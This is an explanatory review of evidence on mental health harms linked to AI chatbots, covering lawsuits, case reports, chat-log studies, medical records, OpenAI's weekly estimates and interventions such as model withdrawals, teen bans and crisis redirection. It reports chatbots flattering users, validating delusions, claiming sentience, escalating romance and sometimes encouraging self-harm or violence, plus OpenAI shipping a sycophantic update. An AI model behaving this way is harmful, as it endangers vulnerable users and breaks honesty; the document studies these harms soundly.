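Two suicides have shaped the public debate. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, who was 16, used ChatGPT. Their families sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the deaths.

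Setzer's mother brought the first federal case to allege that a chatbot caused a user's death, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026, CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death, and lawyers filed seven more suits against the company in November 2025. In August 2026, Diel and colleagues wrote that courts had still not ruled on the claims in this field.

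Lawsuits can produce evidence that researchers rarely get, such as complete conversations and internal company documents. But a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win.

News coverage is selective too. In Hudon's collection, 19 of the 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. But newspapers are more likely to report a child's death than a child's hospital stay, and several of Hudon's search terms included the word "suicide", so these figures don't show that troubled teenagers are more likely to die than troubled adults.

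Doctors' case reports are more reliable about symptoms because a clinician has examined the patient. They can also show that several causes may be present at once. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors looked for a physical illness. Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes the chatbot as one of several factors and not the main cause.

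Other patients had no obvious vulnerability. Clinicians have described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who became delusional while using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. This case makes it plausible that a chatbot can contribute to a first episode of psychosis, though people his age also develop psychosis without using chatbots.

Drug-safety researchers usually check whether symptoms stop when the exposure stops and return when it resumes. This is hard to do with chatbots because patients who enter hospital often lose access to the chatbot just as they start medication and begin to sleep, and any of these changes could explain their recovery.

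Clinicians' impressions suggest that such patients are no longer isolated cases. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One forensic psychiatrist evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year and said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a third of the mental health professionals who responded had encountered AI psychosis. That survey had only 97 responses, and people who have seen a case are more likely to answer a survey about it.

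### What 185 people told a support group

Individual accounts of harm from chatbots are the equivalent of spontaneous reports of drug side effects. The largest collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses to a form on the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and unusable responses left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew them.

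Clinically experienced raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). Of those 102 reports, 50 described the chatbot validating the beliefs. Many people had become isolated or lost relationships or jobs, and four reports described a death by suicide.

The 55.1% is less precise than it looks. Before a third rater settled their disagreements, the two raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement:

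$$\kappa = \frac{0.708 - 0.392}{1 - 0.392} \approx 0.52$$

The third rater therefore had to decide roughly 54 of the 185 reports. The moderate agreement isn't surprising, because the raters were working from short accounts and couldn't always tell how firmly someone held a belief.

The form included a direct question for relatives about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real, which may help explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme. It had no question for relatives about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so the study's overall figure for previous mental illness, 32.4%, is probably too low. The figure was 54.7% among users who wrote for themselves.

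Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released an unusually sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model that April, meaning one especially prone to flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. ChatGPT also gained a memory that carried over between conversations.

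The April update can't explain the whole cluster, because OpenAI withdrew it the same month. GPT-4o may have remained sycophantic enough to cause harm afterwards, and the new memory feature remained in place. But the cluster could also reflect growing use, or the timing of the form. It opened in August 2025, and people whose problems had begun in the previous few months may have been the most likely to fill it in. If changes to ChatGPT were responsible, harms involving other chatbots should not cluster in the same months, but the 86 dated reports are too few to test this convincingly.

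### What the conversations show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled every message using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious machines, and died by suicide during a conversation.

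The researchers read every message that the AI model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them a third of the time and discouraged them 16.7% of the time. At one point the paper gives the rate of encouragement for violent thoughts as 17%, apparently by confusing the two figures.

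These conversations show, without relying on patients' memories, that chatbots used by millions of people sometimes supported delusions and self-harm. But Moore and colleagues included only conversations that showed signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group. They found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but their definition included summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. The same model might therefore score nearly as high in ordinary conversations, such as helping someone plan a holiday.

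It is also unclear why conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who had fallen in love with a chatbot may have had more to say to it. Analysing the conversations of equally heavy users who stayed well would help to distinguish these explanations.

Several of these sources also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied conversations to Moore and colleagues and accounts to Morrin and colleagues, and some of Moore's participants had already appeared in prominent news stories. News stories, support-group reports and chat logs may therefore include some of the same people, which would make them less than three independent confirmations.

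Simulated conversations avoid this problem because researchers can give every chatbot the same script. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which every model reinforced delusions to some degree and, on average, offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Simulations can compare models, but they can't show how a bad answer affects a real person, who may ignore it. Results also go out of date. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats Moore and colleagues studied, and in later tests, newer models were more likely to challenge delusions.

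### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Medical records are useful because they don't depend on patients coming forward to blame a chatbot. In Denmark, researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions.

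The search covered more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, but only 181 notes from 126 patients contained one of the terms. Besides the 38 patients with possible harm, 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

The rate of harm can't be calculated from 38 cases among 53,974 patients (0.07%), because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, and their doctors did not routinely ask. If a fifth of them were users and doctors recorded only one harmful case in ten, there would be 380 cases among about 10,800 users, or 3.5%, which is fifty times 0.07%. But if most of the 38 patients would have deteriorated at the same time without a chatbot, the harm caused by chatbots would be close to zero.

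Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks it found only "the tip of the iceberg". He argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, though he accepts that the study doesn't prove causation. His warning is reasonable for patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who may lose little by being careful.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026), a larger American study, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

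Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That could be right, but doctors also take a fuller history when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to notice chatbot use then.

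The 0.013% figure is almost certainly too low. One Vanderbilt psychologist told the New York Times about seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. One psychologist is unlikely to have seen a quarter of all the cases at a large medical centre over more than three years. Many doctors probably did not ask about chatbots or did not record the answer.

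Bergson and colleagues also say that their Vanderbilt figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two numbers differ fivefold. They also measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure covers patients whose doctors recorded harm over several years, while OpenAI's covers users whose messages looked worrying in one week.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

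OpenAI published that estimate in October 2025, along with figures on suicide and emotional reliance. The company had about 800 million weekly users, so even very small percentages represent many people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
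| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are the only public figures of this kind that cover ChatGPT's whole user base. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI has validated them. OpenAI used automated classifiers, and even a small error rate can greatly distort estimates of rare conditions. A classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false cases of psychosis or mania a week, which is most of the 560,000 reported.

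OpenAI's figures would not measure harm even if they were accurate. Some people in any population of 800 million are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, so the useful number is the difference between ChatGPT users and similar people who don't use it. If 0.15% of similar non-users also had suicidal plans or intentions that week, the excess would be zero, but if only 0.10% did, it would be 400,000 people. OpenAI's figures don't show which is closer to the truth. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may also be looking for help, and the conversation may provide it.

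An excess of mental health problems among chatbot users would not prove that chatbots cause harm either, because people may turn to chatbots when they are already unwell (confounding by indication). In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations of 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. Those with more symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness, relationships and mental health, often late at night.

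Surveys that ask users directly about harm give far larger numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That would be an emergency if it were accurate. But the survey did not collect their conversations, and some may have been joking or have interpreted the question loosely. Diel and colleagues cite another survey in which regular users seldom reported harmful content. Comparing respondents' answers with their chat histories would show how far to trust the answers.

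### How a few cases become 77 incidents

News-based databases can mislead about trends because they count stories, and one death can generate dozens. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched two databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm.

The first was the OECD's AI incident monitor. It contained eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

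The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem, because a few of its entries represented thousands of people. An automated count of its 12 matching records for 2025 produced a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Most of that total came from two entries, one of which reported OpenAI's estimate of the number of suicidal users. Only six of the 12 records described individual people.

These databases can also record existing research as a new incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is a record of the Danish study. Its AI-generated explanation says that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening conditions and suicides, although the researchers had said they could not show causation. Counting both the record and the study would count the same 38 patients twice and make the evidence of harm look stronger than it is.

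Cleaning up the records doesn't reveal the true number of cases, since most never reach a newspaper. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate it from user numbers and OpenAI's data. They put the number of American conversations about suicide or self-harm at roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them:

$$\frac{2.4}{4} = 60\% \qquad \frac{4}{12} \approx 33\%$$

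By this estimate, there were more bad responses overall, but each conversation became safer. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's figures apply to every other chatbot and that the share of users who discuss suicide stayed the same for two years. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers' model gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell. A "bad response" is also defined by what the chatbot wrote, whether or not it affected the reader.

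### Experiments and studies that follow people over time

The best-known experiment is a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for personal or impersonal conversations, for four weeks. Diel and colleagues report that the assigned differences had no significant effect, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes and were more dependent on it.

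The second result has received more attention, but it is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led some of them to talk more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using one is worse than not using one.

The 981-person trial was also far too small to study rare crises. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial of that size should include about 0.7 such people a week. Even a trial ten times larger would have trouble detecting a doubling of that rate.

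A study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice found that anxiety and depression at the start predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that distress leads to dependence more than the reverse, which is evidence against the simplest claim, that chatbots are making teenagers depressed. The study doesn't rule out harm to a small group, because a few badly affected adolescents might not noticeably change the average.

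Experiments have found some effects on healthy people. Morrin and colleagues cite research in *Science* in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to treat others considerately and more dependent on the AI. According to Diel and colleagues, the best-supported harm is that people who hand mental work to a chatbot perform worse on related tasks afterwards. Neither effect is a psychiatric illness, but the first makes the proposed cause of AI-associated delusions more plausible because it shows that a flattering chatbot can change how people think and act.

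### Evidence that chatbots help

Benefits matter because any restriction on chatbots would take some of them away. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, run by the researchers who built it. The trial included 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Moore and colleagues report that symptoms fell significantly more in those who used Therabot than in those on a waiting list.

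The waiting list probably makes the benefit look larger than it was, because people on it knew they were getting nothing while the others received a new treatment and regular attention. Therabot was also a specialised product used under close supervision, so its results are weak evidence of how a general-purpose chatbot affects a suicidal teenager.

Studies of commercial products are usually weaker. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with the company that makes Ash, and the study had no control group. People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, as the antidepressant prescription records showed, so many would have improved in a month anyway. Besides sleep and life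 satisfaction, the study did measure inflated self-perception. Every trial of a mental health chatbot should measure this too, because grandiose beliefs are among the harms people most often report.

As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Yet general-purpose chatbots provide most of the emotional support that people get from AI, and their benefits are about as poorly measured as their harms. Diel and colleagues deliberately left benefits out of their review and warn against concluding from it that chatbots do more harm than good.

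### How strong the evidence is for each harm

Neither study of medical records compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots. A case-control study could provide a comparison group fairly cheaply. Researchers would recruit people in their first psychotic episode and similar people without psychosis, then compare how much each group had used chatbots beforehand. If 20% of the people without psychosis were heavy users, a study with about 170 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a link if heavy users had twice the odds of psychosis.

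The hard part would be establishing whether the heavy chatbot use or the psychosis came first. Psychosis often develops over months, and Diel and colleagues cite research showing that people in the early stages often search the internet about their strange experiences. Some of them now presumably ask a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. Dated conversations would show the order much better than patients' memories.

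Until such a study exists, the evidence is very uneven.

| Possible harm | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give dangerous replies to people in crisis | Real conversations (Moore and colleagues) and simulated tests | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| Chatbots worsen existing delusions | Conversations, case reports, Danish and Vanderbilt records | Moderate, with no reliable rate |
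| Chatbots trigger psychosis in healthy people | A few case reports and three Vanderbilt patients | Weak |
| Chatbots contribute to suicides | Lawsuits, news stories and four deaths reported to the Human Line Project | Credible concern in individual cases, but no evidence on rates |
| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Surveys, interviews and the OpenAI–MIT trial | Moderate that it happens, weak that chatbots are the main cause |
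| Chatbots cause loneliness, anxiety or depression | Mostly correlations, with some evidence that distress comes first | Weak |
| Relying on chatbots weakens performance on mental tasks | Several small experiments | Moderate for short-term effects, unknown for lasting ones |

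## What harm can an intervention on a chatbot do?

The best-documented harm is grief. When a company abruptly changes or removes a chatbot, some users react as if they had lost a friend or partner. It is much less clear whether the grief lasts, whether teenagers shut out of one chatbot move to a worse one, or whether helpline messages drive away the people who need them. Several of the most striking warnings about such measures are arguments that still need testing.

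### Replika's companions change overnight

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion. Roughly half of its users are in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without telling them. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

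Only paying subscribers had access to the feature, so a measure prompted by concern for children in Italy probably mainly affected adults in other countries.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 4 in the 33 days before the change to 63 in the 26 days after it, about a twentyfold increase in the daily rate. But users were posting more overall, so the share of posts with such phrases rose only fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%.

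No similar swing occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change very probably caused the reaction. We can't tell from the posts how many people it hurt, because unhappy users had more reason to write than indifferent ones. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern depression and similar problems, 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed the changes to Replika. The data end on 28 February, so they don't cover users' reactions after 24 March, when the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

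The researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Each imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold towards them, and some also read that they could return to the earlier version. The table gives their average agreement, out of 100, with statements about mourning the companion.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
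| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced the imagined grief but left most of it. It also raised the score among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps by making them suspect a change. In a separate experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's language skills raised the score from 14 to 21. People may misjudge how they would feel, but these results suggest that improving a chatbot can upset its users.

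### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. It retired the model again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

The first withdrawal of GPT-4o came with the launch of GPT-5, and safety was at most part of the reason. OpenAI did list less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and it had already withdrawn GPT-4o's sycophantic April update. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied also involved GPT-4o, but that would be true of almost any collection of chats from that period, because GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

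Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent other users. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, but the study measured only an association between the words people used, which can't establish that one caused the other.

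Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and covers both withdrawals. Wu concludes that users don't necessarily see a newer model as a replacement for the old one. Some of the grief in such posts is intense. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning over the lost bond.

But Lai and Wu both studied public posts, and neither measured anyone's health before and after losing the model. Two weeks' notice may have made the second withdrawal easier to bear. OpenAI could have tested this by giving randomly chosen users longer notice than others and asking both groups about their mood and sleep.

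### Character.AI shuts out teenagers

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use the site to make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

Preventing teenagers from having long private conversations with a chatbot character is meant to make them less likely to become dependent on the character or hear it encourage self-harm. The limit could backfire if teenagers lied about their age, moved to a product with weaker safeguards, or lost the only place where they talked about their problems.

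Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors upset some teenagers. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, quotes one who "cried over it for days". Others felt some relief. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a self-described teenager who was angry about the ban but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally".

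There seems to be no public data on where the teenagers went. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Character.AI users on Reddit discussing other platforms and sharing tools for moving to them, but it wasn't specifically about teenagers. People who talk about leaving may also stay. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) studied Reddit's action against four of its communities by examining discussion on a rival site, Voat. It warns that talk of migration doesn't show that identifiable users moved.

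Others may have stayed by giving a false age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to evade, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages under the new policy. A 15-year-old who registers as a 25-year-old is not counted as a minor and gets the adult product. If many did this, the limit would look more successful than it was, and those teenagers would have less protection than before.

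The number of people affected is also uncertain. In November 2026, state attorneys general said that Character.AI held data from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). But many of those accounts may have been inactive for years.

Teenagers who kept their accounts now face another loss. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared. It has since found a buyer. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults will keep their characters and chat histories, but the sale excludes under-18 accounts and their data. This keeps teenagers' private conversations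 from the new owner, but presumably also means that they will lose whatever they still have on the platform when the sale closes. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December if a court approves it.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. That may be right, but until someone finds out what teenagers did after Character.AI's limit, it is hard to judge either this view or the opposite claim that the limit protected them.

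### Crisis redirection can miss people and put them off

Crisis redirection means answering signs of suicidal thinking with a helpline or a referral to human help. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that when a user mentions self-harm or shows signs of psychosis, the chatbot should stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human support. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025), a BMJ news analysis, cites a Polish test in which none of 29 chatbots responded adequately to simulated crises.

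A scripted reply may feel like rejection. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts for the first time may receive a phone number and a change of tone, conclude that the subject is forbidden, and never raise it again. The Replika episode offers weak, indirect support for this. Posts containing the word "rejection" were among the most negative after the change, but those users were reacting to the loss of a sexual or romantic relationship, which may differ from how a suicidal person responds to a helpline number.

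Scripts can also miss the danger they are supposed to catch. Estelle Smith, a computer scientist, told National Geographic that when she used a mental health chatbot called Woebot in 2022, it refused to discuss her direct statements about suicide and told her to seek professional help. But when she described in less obvious words a dangerous thought that really troubled her, it praised her. One person's experience can't show how often this happens.

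Any automatic detector will also redirect people who are not in crisis. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 798.8 million. The share of redirected users who are false positives would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 798.8}{0.01 \times 798.8 + 0.9 \times 1.2} \approx 0.88$$

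with the numbers of users in millions. That 88% might include novelists, nurses and people mourning a relative. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users, false positives would still make up about 43% of the total.

The harm from these errors depends on what the chatbot does next. A helpline number below an otherwise normal reply would barely inconvenience a novelist, but ending the conversation would be worse. OpenAI has used a measure in between. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu describes this as part of the dispute over GPT-4o. A more careful model may well give better answers, but the user may notice a sudden change of personality just after confiding something painful. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people said they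 would mourn a companion that suddenly turned cold.

Redirection also needs to result in people getting help. Companies could give users a dedicated helpline link so that helplines can count how many people use it. They could also randomly vary whether the chatbot ends the conversation after giving the helpline number or keeps talking until the user has contacted someone. More contacts would be encouraging, but fewer mentions of suicide in later chats would be harder to interpret, because users might feel better or have learned what not to type.

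### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some companies remind users that they are talking to software, and some laws now require this. The reminders are meant to make users less attached to the chatbot. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, questioned whether they do in a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that "the evidence does not currently support this idea".

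The researchers point out that many people confide in chatbots because they aren't human and won't judge or tease them. A reminder might therefore encourage people to reveal more. The pair are concerned that these disclosures lack the protection people have when they talk to a doctor or lawyer, according to WUWM, a Milwaukee public radio station.

Their most serious concern is about isolated users, who may find it painful to hear that their companion isn't real. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo suggests that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thinking, because a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. She mentions a young person who had expressed this wish and died by suicide.

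That case shows that a user can have this wish, but not that a reminder caused it. The commentary is an argument, and according to Michigan State University (2026), it urges researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human could backfire with the people who seem most likely to benefit from them, those with AI-associated delusions, who often believe that the chatbot is conscious. Someone who thinks a company is silencing a conscious machine could take the company's reminder as further proof. A company could test reminders on ordinary users fairly simply, by randomly assigning them to frequent reminders, a single notice or none, then measuring attachment, loneliness and how much they disclosed. It would have to report the results for isolated users separately.

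General warnings could also lead people to give up a chatbot without getting other help. Stokel-Walker quotes a former mental health director of NHS England who said that people should not rely on ChatGPT for mental health advice or therapy. Such advice does some good if it sends people to a clinician. But after the antidepressant warning, treatment fell and other care doesn't seem to have replaced it. The same could happen with chatbots, though for now that is a prediction based on a different product.

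### People with no other help

Some users have few alternatives to chatbots. In England, the share of people aged 16 to 64 with a common mental health condition rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024, and Stokel-Walker reports that demand for mental health services has risen by 21% since 2016. If chatbots refused to talk to anyone who mentioned a mental health problem, some of those people would join long waiting lists and others might get no help.

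Laura Vowels, a psychologist who has studied using ChatGPT for relationship therapy, tells Stokel-Walker that a ban would fail as the prohibition of alcohol did. She expects companies to relabel their products as "wellness" apps and sell them without oversight from a therapist or psychiatrist. She also points out that two years is a long time in the life of a 12-year-old. Roman Raczka, president of the British Psychological Society, accepts chatbots as an addition to human care but warns that they can create an "illusion of connection". He wants the government to spend more on mental health staff.

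Both views are plausible, but neither comes with data on what happens to people who lose access. A waiting list shows that people need help, but a chatbot may not provide it. Without a chatbot, some users would have had no support, while others would have called a friend or pushed harder for an appointment. A restriction could harm the first group and benefit the second, and nobody knows how large either group is.

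### Does grief show that the intervention was wrong?

Supporters of strict limits can argue that a teenager who cries for days after losing a chatbot was already too dependent on it, and that the company should have acted sooner. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) calls young users' reaction to Character.AI's restrictions telling. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw the attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern in itself, because a model that is good at responding to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

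Some users come to agree with an intervention. Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026) includes an account by someone whose therapist advised them to give up a chatbot. They now think it was "beginning to be an addictive relationship", but they found themselves turning to AI again during another difficult period.

Suddenly removing a chatbot may harm users who depend on it. Doctors usually reduce some sedatives gradually after long use, because stopping abruptly can be dangerous for dependent patients. Strong attachment to a chatbot could likewise be a good reason both to end the relationship and to end it slowly. But if a feature is doing serious harm now, such as encouraging someone's delusions, it would make little sense to spend a month phasing it out.

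Grief also usually fades. The Replika data cover less than four weeks after the change, and the studies of GPT-4o did not follow individual users' health, so they can't show whether users suffered lasting harm or only a couple of weeks of distress.

Companies also benefit from the claim that safety measures backfire, because attached users are more likely to keep paying. After the Replika change, 321 posts mentioned refunds, about five times as many as contained the mental health phrases. The company restored erotic roleplay for existing users within seven weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much of that decision was due to concern for users rather than revenue. De Freitas and colleagues, some of whom are marketing researchers, conclude that the most effective approach is to avoid changes that make a companion seem like someone else. A company that followed that advice strictly could never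 correct a companion that users love because it flatters them.

The distress is still real, but a company that cites it as a reason to leave a product alone should have to measure it. Researchers would need to record users' sleep, mood, loneliness and contact with other people, clinicians and helplines for several months, rather than rely on posts and complaints from the first week. They would also need to track people who left the platform, because otherwise they would count those who moved to a riskier chatbot as successes.

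Serious self-harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 teenage users need hospital treatment for self-harm in a given month, and that losing a chatbot raises this by half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase within a month, researchers would need hospital records for about 260,000 teenagers who lost access and another 260,000 who kept it for that month. A very large platform could provide enough users if it chose at random who lost access first, but the teenagers who kept access would spend another month with a product the company had decided was unsafe for them.

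Finding out where people go would be much easier. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen former users could estimate the share who had moved to another chatbot to within about three percentage points, if most of them replied.

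## How have AI companies responded to early signs of harm?

OpenAI has usually reacted quickly to public complaints about ChatGPT and more slowly to warnings from its own staff. The clearest example is an April 2025 update that made the chatbot flatter its users. Some of the company's testers had sensed a problem, but OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it. The company began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

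Outsiders can trace this decision closely because OpenAI published two accounts of it and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The newspaper's investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), also covers earlier warnings.

### Warnings before the April update

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology. Some OpenAI employees worried that lonely or depressed people were coming to depend on it. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested OpenAI's language model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice when asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Other employees argued that adults should be free to use such products. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models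 for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The emails were a signal in the sense drug regulators use, but they were easy to misread because the writers were delighted with ChatGPT, while people who write to a company about a harmful product are usually unhappy with it.

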